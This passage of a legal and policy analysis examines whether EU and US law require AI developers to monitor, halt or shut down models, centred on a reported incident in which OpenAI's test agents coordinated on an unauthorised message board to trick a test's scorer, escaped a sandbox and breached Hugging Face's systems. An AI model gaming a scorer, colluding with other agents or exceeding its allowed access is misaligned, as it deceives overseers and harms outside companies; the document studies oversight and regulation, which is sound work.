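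Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined how the agents behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary with the same title that the agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of the cheating. About 700 agents joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

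Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI requested the investigation and confined it to 7–13 July. The investigators were unpaid and had access to about 1,300 records of agents' work, but their remit did not include assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The investigation therefore does not independently confirm OpenAI's statements on their adequacy.

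OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed", so the incident meets the condition of no meaningful human involvement better than most hiring tools do. But it meets almost none of the other conditions for a right to contest. The agents chose Hugging Face as a possible source of help with the test, not on the basis of any assessment of a person. Hugging Face is a company, so the GDPR gives it no right to contest decisions. Even South Africa's law, which does protect companies, would require a decision based on a profile of the company.

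Suppose the private data included a Hugging Face user's messages. She would be identifiable and the agents would have wronged her, but they would not have refused her anything or judged her, so a reviewer would have nothing to reconsider. Other parts of data protection law, such as the rules on security and breach notification, might help her, and Hugging Face might claim damages. But neither she nor Hugging Face could have used any of this to make OpenAI stop the agents during the attack.

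### Objections from data protection law

The SCHUFA ruling treated producing a credit score as the decision where a lender drew strongly on that score. By this reasoning, an AI developer might seem to make the decision, because its computers may produce the score that leads to the applicant's rejection.

The software firm is closer to SCHUFA's position than the AI developer is. SCHUFA held data about OQ, chose how to weigh it, and sold scores for rating people. The software firm also decides what its scores measure, and it writes the instructions for the language model. The AI developer receives a CV and an instruction and returns text, often without knowing whether the customer is rejecting an applicant or correcting spelling. A court could still extend SCHUFA to the developer, perhaps because nobody else can find out why the model misread a date. But the claimant would still need to have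 lost something because of a score. The ruling can change which company is treated as having made a decision, but it does not apply where nobody has been scored.

Data protection law does apply to general-purpose models at an earlier stage, because developers train them on text that contains personal data. People can ask a developer to disclose or erase the data it holds about them, and regulators can act before anyone uses the model to make a decision. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks, which for people in Italy had nearly the same effect as a halt duty.

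The authority's reasons, however, included the legal basis for using personal data in training and the lack of age checks, not the possibility that the model might act outside OpenAI's control. A developer could comply with data protection law and still build a model that escapes its test environment. The Italian order shows that a data protection regulator can stop a general-purpose model, but only if the developer has breached data protection law.

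AI agents give contest rights a larger role. Suppose the logistics company lets an agent built on a general-purpose model manage its customer accounts, and the agent closes a self-employed trader's account after two late payments. Nobody at the company asked it to do that. Article 22 does not require the company to have intended the machine to decide, so the trader could probably rely on it if losing the account affected him seriously enough. Contest rights may become more useful as companies give agents more freedom, because agents will make more decisions that nobody planned.

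The trader would still need the company to work out that its agent had closed the account, which may be difficult even for AI developers. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, says in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that AI companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. And the trader's right would cover only what the agent decided about him. The same agent could delete the company's backups or attack a competitor's network without making a decision about any person.

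### Whether operator control does better

Operator control requires neither a decision nor a complaint, so it should suit general-purpose models better. OpenAI's account of the incident supports this. The company had systems that monitored agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It believes its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board.

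OpenAI has since adopted something close to operator control for itself. It now requires monitoring whenever it tests its more capable models with access to tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These measures address two of Perez's questions: who may order a stop and what evidence justifies it, although OpenAI chose the answers itself and could change them.

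Küsters, a digital policy expert at the think tank cep, doubts in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that monitoring an agent's reasoning offers much protection in practice. An investigator may easily recognise a warning sign in one record, but a system searching millions of records for the same sign could raise too many false alarms to be useful. Küsters was responding to a conference talk that OpenAI staff gave on 5 August. OpenAI explained in a fuller account three weeks later that the monitors did not run on these tests, so the lack of alerts is not evidence that they fail. OpenAI believes they would have worked, but this is not strong evidence either, because it tested them afterwards on an incident it already understood.

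Even if monitoring works, the operator control duties in most of the laws discussed so far would not have required it here, because they depend on what a system is for. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, apart from regulated products and their safety components, the AI Act's high-risk class covers only systems that a provider intends for one of eight listed areas. A general-purpose model on its own has no such intended use. OpenAI was using its agents to measure hacking ability, which is not a listed area, and nobody intended them to attack Hugging Face. Korea's Article 34 and Vietnam's list of 46 high-risk systems are also based on particular uses.

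This makes sense for a hiring tool, because a lawmaker can predict its main risks from its use in selecting people for jobs. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on the tacit assumptions that people can draw a boundary around a system when they deploy it and that its risks then stay fairly stable. An agent's risks can change as soon as it gains access to another tool or, as in July, starts taking suggestions from other agents, so it is hard to predict what the agent might do from the use its provider intended.

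The EU dealt with part of this problem late in the Act's negotiation by adding separate rules for general-purpose models. In Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026), Virkkunen argues that the Act does not need updating for agents, because its provisions on generative AI and risk mitigation already cover them.

The two conceptions therefore fail for different reasons. A right to contest decisions fails because there is no decision to contest, and extending the right to more companies or models would not change that. Operator control already consists of the right activities, since OpenAI needed to monitor its agents, intervene and stop them, but most laws require it only for certain uses. A legislature can change that by basing the duty on a model's capabilities.

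### Internal use before release

A duty based on a model's capabilities may still start too late if it begins only at release. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Küsters concludes that this exemption probably covers the July tests. He adds that the Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to providers whose models are already on the market, which leaves no clear way to report an incident like this one. *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Next Web article about a separate incident, identifies the same gap in the case of the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible.

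The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains that such testing means a temporary trial outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. But a break-in that the developer did not plan or know about hardly fits that description.

However, the exemption may not cover the whole incident. Greenblatt estimates that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the activity. If OpenAI had already put that model on the EU market, it could not easily claim that further tests of it took place before release. The company's duties might then depend on which model carried out each part of the attack, although the effect on Hugging Face was the same either way.

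Developers also use unreleased models for ordinary work. A company could spend months using one to write its own software or run experiments, with access to its internal systems. If it did this in California, it would not be making the model available or putting it into service in the EU. A right to contest decisions would apply only if the company used the model to make decisions about people, such as ranking applicants for a job in its Dublin office. The GDPR would protect those applicants whether or not the model was on sale. But a model that only writes code makes no decisions about people, so its internal use can fall outside both conceptions of oversight even if it could cause far more damage than a hiring tool.

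The Commission may read the exemption more narrowly. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which summarises the Euronews report, says that experts think the Act does not apply, while a Commission official argues that it can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The wording gives the official some support, because Article 2(8) exempts testing activities, and an attack on another company's live systems is hard to describe as testing.

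But on that reading the Act would begin to apply only after the model had escaped its barriers, so OpenAI would have been free to run the tests without monitors. A cautious developer might take precautions anyway, since it could not be sure that its agents would stay inside, but the law would not require them from a developer that felt confident.

The Commission has started asking questions but has not settled this point. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before making them public. Anthropic's models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies then handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office, the part of the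 Commission that supervises general-purpose models, found the documents insufficient and sent requests for information. On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

Virkkunen told ECO that the companies must always report such incidents and have done so, but that the Commission learned of some cases from the press. Her statement suggests that the Commission considers reporting compulsory, but leaves unclear how that fits with the exemption. Requests for information don't resolve the question either. A court might have to settle it if the Commission found a breach and the company argued that the Act did not apply to its tests.

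Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, through guidance or a dedicated procedure, how developers must report serious incidents during testing. He compares AI with aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft. The comparison is apt because developers run their most demanding tests before release, when they know least about what a new model will do. But reporting comes after an incident, so a reporting duty alone would not have made OpenAI watch its agents or stop them sooner.

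## How the EU regulates loss of control of general-purpose models

The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic rest on a separate part of the AI Act, which bases a developer's duties on its model's capabilities rather than on how customers use it. These rules have applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice supplies most of the detail and requires every signatory to assess the risk of losing control.

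### Which models face the extra duties

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread widely through products built on them. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in South Korea's Article 32. The European Commission is reviewing the EU threshold.

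The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face these duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. They suggested raising it or taking account of what models can do. South Korea's threshold has the opposite problem of covering hardly anyone.

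Under Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces, the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

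None of these duties mentions loss of control, but the Act's preamble, as given on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that need attention, along with models copying themselves or training other models. A recital creates no duty, but this one makes it hard for a developer to argue that loss of control falls outside Article 55.

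### What a signatory must assess

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns Article 55 into ten commitments. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents.

The Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A developer could therefore lose control of a model it could still switch off. The attack on Hugging Face arguably fits this definition because OpenAI was not directing its agents at the time, although OpenAI's main problem seems to have been not knowing what they were doing.

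For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how it might arise, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. For example, a coding agent might copy itself to an outside server. The developer would then consider whether the model can evade oversight or replicate itself, and whether it tends to resist changes to its goals or collude with other models, a risk the July attack demonstrated.

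A model might also behave well only because it has detected a test. The Code therefore requires methods that reduce this risk, and testers must have adequate access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

The full assessment must take place at least before the model goes on sale, with lighter tests throughout its life. These checks differ from monitoring what each agent does. The Code mentions monitoring a model's inputs and outputs only as an example of a safeguard, so it would not clearly have required OpenAI to run its monitors during the July tests. It does call for sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep a model from escaping, but OpenAI's agents got out of one.

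### When a signatory must not proceed

A signatory must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. It does this by defining measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and describing the safeguards each tier would require.

Suppose a developer sets a tier for models that can copy themselves to an outside server in half of test runs, and its new model does so in 45%. The developer can't simply treat the model as below the tier, because the Code requires a safety margin for testing errors and later improvements in the model. If the developer concludes that the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding.

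The commitment covers developing and using a model as well as selling it, so a developer could in principle have to pause a training run or stop using a model internally. However, the specific steps that the Code lists are mostly market measures, such as withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Code does not specify how to pause a training run or who must have the authority to do so.

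### What happens after an incident

The Code sets deadlines for an initial report to the AI Office, and where applicable to national authorities, once a developer knows or has good reason to suspect that its model contributed to a serious incident.

| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of storage | 5 days |
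| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so the four days OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack would not normally have counted towards the five-day deadline. This favours developers that monitor their agents poorly, since they find out later and so may report later.

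The developer must update its report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must explain the causes, including any safeguards that failed, and reconsider whether the model's risks are still acceptable. The reporting rules do not require it to switch the model off in the meantime, but if it finds the risks are no longer acceptable, the commitment not to proceed applies again.

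### Who signed and what it commits them to

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In July 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Signing is voluntary, and the Code is not legally binding. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as the default way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Meta still has to comply with Article 55 for any model that meets the test for systemic risk, and must demonstrate its compliance to the Commission by other adequate means. Whether a signatory keeps its commitments does not by itself determine whether it has complied with the Act.

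The Code still has some legal weight. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The article does not specify whether a broken commitment should increase the fine.

### Whether this amounts to a halt duty

EU law can require a developer to stop a model in some circumstances, but it does not expressly require the developer to keep the ability to do so.

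| | Commitment not to proceed | Commission's power over a model | Duty to keep a shutdown capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Code of Practice | Article 93 of the AI Act | No express rule |
| Who decides? | The developer | The Commission | – |
| What can it stop? | Development, sale or use | Availability on the EU market | – |
| What if the developer ignores it? | No automatic penalty, but it may breach Article 55 | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | – |

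The commitment not to proceed comes closest to a duty to halt because it can apply before a model is released. But it binds only signatories, and each signatory judges its own risks. Article 55 itself requires a developer to mitigate systemic risks but does not mention stopping.

The Commission's power is part of the law and applies whether or not a developer has signed the code of practice. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. Refusing can lead to a fine, so the request works much like an order.

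Article 93 is better suited to a model that is too dangerous to remain on sale than to an agent attacking another company's computers. The Commission can require safeguards only after it has evaluated the model and found serious grounds for concern. It may also talk to the developer first and make the developer's promises binding. It must hear the developer before imposing a fine. A recall does little if the developer has published the model's weights, because people who have downloaded them can keep running their copies.

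Neither Article 55 nor the Code expressly requires a shutdown capability. The Code's eight examples of safeguards include filtering training data and releasing a model in stages, but not a means of shutting it down. A regulator could argue that the requirement is implied, because the Code defines loss of control partly as being unable to shut a model down, and a developer with no tested way to do so would struggle to justify calling that risk acceptable. This is a good argument, but it does not settle how quickly the shutdown must work or whether it must reach copies outside the developer's own computers.

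The EU's rules are therefore uneven in the same way as South Korea's. From December 2027, Article 14 will require the warehouse company's hiring tool to have a stop function, but the rules only imply that the far more capable model behind it needs one.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It may also ask for source code and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model (European Commission, *Article 92*). The digital omnibus delayed the rules for hiring tools, but the proposed delay did not directly affect these powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

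The Commission first used its investigatory powers under the AI Act in August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Probably fewer had to answer questions about safety, because Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests and attributes the figure of 30 to the one about copyright and training data. The other set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name its recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models.

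On 9 October Virkkunen convened the Commission's panel of scientific experts. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, she spoke of incidents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators had lost control of agents. Several news outlets then reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. As of mid-October, the Commission had announced no breach or penalty, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*.

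"Investigation" may be too strong a word for the AI Office's requests for information. In November Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission always starts with such requests and could also open investigations. The AI Office was still analysing replies to earlier requests when it sent its questions of 6 November, including one about which models had behaved unexpectedly.

If the Commission alleges a breach, the companies can rely on the Act's definition of a general-purpose model as well as the exemption for testing in Article 2(8). IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI could argue that the unreleased model mainly responsible for the July attack was never legally a general-purpose model.

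By contrast, the Code's signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Code adopts the Act's definitions, so a signatory could argue that its commitments do not cover a model it never meant to sell. This argument would be weaker if the signatory relied on the model for its ordinary business. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules to models used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

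### Can developers judge their own models?

The main criticism of this system is that developers assess themselves. A signatory sets its own tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable, while competing with companies that may soon release a similar model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that such wide discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents.

Defenders of the Code can reply that the developer must give the AI Office a report justifying its decision, with its test results and random samples of what the model produced. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, and the Commission can check the developer's account by doing its own evaluation of the model.

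These checks have gaps. A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already accepted as safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty. It need not send the AI Office its report until the model goes on sale, and sometimes has up to 15 more business days, so the Office cannot approve the model beforehand. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that occasional checks do not equip regulators to intervene in what agents are doing.

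### How much risk is acceptable?

The Code does not set a maximum probability of losing control of a model. Two developers could test equally dangerous models, apply different tiers and reach opposite decisions, yet both claim to have followed the Code. Apollo Research argues on its *All Governances Papers* page that policymakers lack a shared, practical understanding of what "loss of control" means, although the term appears in the Code and in several American laws and bills.

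Tiers based on capabilities are also a poor fit for loss of control. A tier for hacking ability could have identified OpenAI's agents as dangerous, but it would not have predicted their attack on Hugging Face. The Code lets developers define their tiers partly by a model's tendencies but does not require it.

A fixed numerical limit would also be hard to apply, because nobody can yet measure the probability of losing control well enough to tell whether a model meets it. The Code instead requires developers to explain their criteria in writing and to use testing methods that are at least state of the art. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Code turns the Act's general requirements into concrete standards that will probably make developers' practices safer. The claim is plausible for testing and reporting, which the Code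 covers in detail, but less so for the decision to stop.

The AI Office could make the criteria more consistent by comparing developers' reports and challenging the most lenient tiers. To do this, it needs staff who understand the tests. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter had called for 100.

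## Whether US frontier AI laws require a developer to intervene or halt

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two best-known state laws on frontier models, do not expressly require a developer to stop a dangerous model or to keep the ability to stop one. California's legislature passed such a requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, and the state has since moved away from the idea. American states rely on developers' own safety documents even more than the EU does, whose Code of Practice commits signatories not to proceed when they judge a model's risk unacceptable.

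### How California dropped the shutdown requirement

The vetoed bill was State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It changed several times, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the June 2024 version. A developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before it started training a covered model, meaning one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million of computing power. A full shutdown could mean ending the training run, the model's operation, or the operation of every copy and modified version under the developer's control.

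The bill would also have required each developer to write a safety protocol describing the conditions under which it would shut a model down, and to carry out that protocol. The developer could have chosen the conditions. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off a customer who was training a covered model. The state's Attorney General could have asked a court to order a full shutdown, but only after harm had occurred or if there was an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

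Developers of open models worried that the law would make them build a kill switch into software that anyone could download. The committee replied that the duty covered only models the developers controlled. That limit made the duty practicable, but the law would not have required anyone to be able to stop the downloaded copies.

After the veto, Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025. Under the July amendments described in the same committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a developer would only have had to disclose whether it could fully shut down a model it controlled. A company without that ability could have complied by saying so and continued to sell the model, though the disclosure might have worried its customers and insurers.

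By September, legislators had also removed the shutdown disclosure requirement. The committee's September analysis lists more than a dozen ways the bill had been narrowed to meet opponents' concerns, including dropping the independent audits due to start in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list includes "simplifying disclosure requirements" but does not specifically mention the shutdown disclosure. The final act became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text, which contains no duty to have a shutdown capability or to disclose one.

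### What SB 53 requires when a developer loses control

The act counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a catastrophic risk if a single such incident could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier framework that describes how they approach ten matters. These include reviewing risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, responding to critical safety incidents, and managing the risk that a model in internal use will get around its oversight.

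California's act is clearer than EU law on internal use, because it can cover a model before anyone outside the company has access to it. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

But the framework need only describe the developer's approach. A company could write that senior staff would meet promptly to consider the options if a model evaded its control. This might be a poor plan, but the act sets no minimum standard that would make it unlawful. The committee acknowledged in its September analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

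The act requires a developer that discovers a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act does not require the developer to switch the model off while it prepares either report.

Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The July version also counted loss of control that damaged property. Under the final act, an agent that escaped its developer's control and deleted another company's records would not meet this part of the definition, however expensive the records were to replace. The developer would have to report the damage itself only if it resulted from a catastrophic risk, which has a $1 billion threshold.

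The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no injury results. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception, so the attack on Hugging Face might qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI in this way. Even then, OpenAI's duty would have been to report the attack.

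### Whether a promise to pause is binding

The requirement that a large developer comply with its own framework could, however, indirectly create a legal duty to halt, even though the legislature didn't write one. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to stop training any model that can copy itself to an outside server, and not to resume until it has adequate safeguards. Tests then show that a new model can do this, but the developer keeps training it. The developer has violated its framework, and the Attorney General can sue it for a penalty of up to $1 million.

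This argument is sound, and the duty it identifies is worth having. The Assembly committee quoted the expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom set up after the SB 1047 veto, which pointed out that a company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any existing law. SB 53 makes such a release unlawful for large developers.

The strength of the duty depends on what the developer writes in its framework. The developer does not have to promise to pause, and if it does, it can word the promise weakly. For example, a framework under which the company "may consider pausing" would be almost impossible to breach.

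The developer can also withdraw the promise. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval, and the act does not define an adequate justification. A company could explain that its competitors were not pausing and that it saw no benefit in stopping alone.

The 30-day period leaves unclear whether a change to the framework takes effect when the company makes it or when the company publishes it. Suppose a model passes the copying test on 1 March, the company removes the promise from its framework on 2 March, and it publishes the change on 30 March, having trained the model throughout. The company could argue that the act expressly allows it 30 days to publish a change it has already made. The Attorney General could reply that the company had to comply with the framework on its website, which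 still contained the promise until 30 March. The wording allows either reading, but the second fits the act's purpose better, because under the first the public could never be sure that a published framework was still in force.

The company can easily withdraw its promise to pause if it does so publicly, but it can't lawfully leave the promise on its website and secretly ignore it. The act separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It also makes the promise hard to break in secret by protecting employees who work on critical safety risks from retaliation if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

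In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how it managed catastrophic risk, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If the old pledge had been part of Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the company would have had to publish the change and its reasons, but California could no longer have enforced the pledge after that.

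The pledge may never have been enforceable, because in December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate document as its framework for complying with the California act and had described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The act does not prevent a developer from making its firmest promises in a voluntary policy and more cautious ones in the framework that the state can enforce. A company's lawyers would have good reason to recommend this, so the compliance clause could discourage developers from putting firm promises in their frameworks.

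The maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, is also small for a company that qualifies as a large developer. The act does not specify whether a month of forbidden training is one violation or thirty. It also does not expressly let the Attorney General ask a court to stop the training, and the only injunctions it provides for protect employees from retaliation. But it leaves remedies under other laws intact, so the Attorney General might be able to seek a court order under one of them.

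### New York's deleted ban

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Unlike SB 53, the original version prohibited deployment in some circumstances. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm briefing, large developers could not deploy a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The statute set this standard, so a developer's own framework could not have excused it from complying.

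Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

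Hochul's objection to the ban has some force. "Unreasonable risk" sets no numerical threshold, and two careful developers could disagree about whether the same model poses one. But courts judge whether people took unreasonable risks in ordinary negligence cases, and the legislature could have defined the term more closely instead of deleting the rule. Another weakness of the ban was that it applied only to deployment. The original act defined deployment to include a developer's own use of a model but not training, developing or evaluating one, so the ban would not have stopped a dangerous training run or test.

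New York's amended RAISE Act works much like California's law. Large developers must implement, publish and adhere to their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk, so any duty to intervene or halt will be indirect and will depend on what each developer promises. The amendment also removed the requirement for an annual independent audit. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

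New York may still end up with a stronger version of the duty. Its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, has broad powers to make and enforce rules under the act, and might use them to specify what a framework must contain, perhaps including a shutdown procedure. California gave no agency comparable power over frameworks. How far the department could go is uncertain, since a court might not let it restore by regulation what the legislature had just removed.

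The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and SB 53 both state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", so both legislatures seem to have known that publishing documents would not be enough. This language appears in each act's introductory statements of purpose and creates no duty by itself.

### Audits and certification

An indirect duty works better if an outsider checks whether the developer keeps its promises. California and New York dropped their audit requirements, but Illinois includes one in its frontier bill, SB 315. An auditor with access to training records could discover that a company had kept training after its framework required a pause, which a state official reading the company's website could not. But if the framework never required a pause, an audit that only compares conduct with the framework would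 not identify continued training as a violation.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. A certifier could have required a working shutdown procedure before approving a model. But certification was voluntary, so a developer willing to accept the legal risk could have kept its model running without a certificate.

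### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would go further than any of these state laws. One is H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The copy on Lieu's website, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack did not inspire the draft, though it may have made the bill more urgent.

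The bill would make the Department of Homeland Security write rules requiring certain companies to maintain a shutdown capability. A company would have to be able to:

- stop a system from producing outputs;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The duty would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offers the technology to others through a hosted service or similar interface and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The hosting condition excludes a developer that only publishes its model for others to download, and it also seems to exclude one that keeps its most capable systems to itself. The department would have to review these definitions every year.

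If a "covered incident" occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to use any of these measures, in proportion to the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. Breaking the order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

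The bill defines a covered incident far more broadly than California defines a critical safety incident. It includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also includes some events that harm nobody, such as a system interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Read literally, the last example could cover a customer service agent that started giving unauthorised refunds. The Secretary would have to decide which incidents were serious enough for an order.

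None of these events counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exclusion makes sense when researchers encourage a model to resist shutdown in a laboratory test and it does so, but it is harder to apply when a test goes wrong, as OpenAI's did in July. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that breaks into another company's live systems is arguably no longer in one. But the bill doesn't separately define "other structured testing", so a developer could argue that the whole episode was still part of such a test. A sentence in the bill could settle this dispute, which is almost the same as the one over the EU's exemption for research and testing.

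### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it would not require developers to build a shutdown mechanism. Its definition of catastrophic risk largely follows California's, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The bill's main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

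The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but without notice if the danger was too imminent. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making new findings. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

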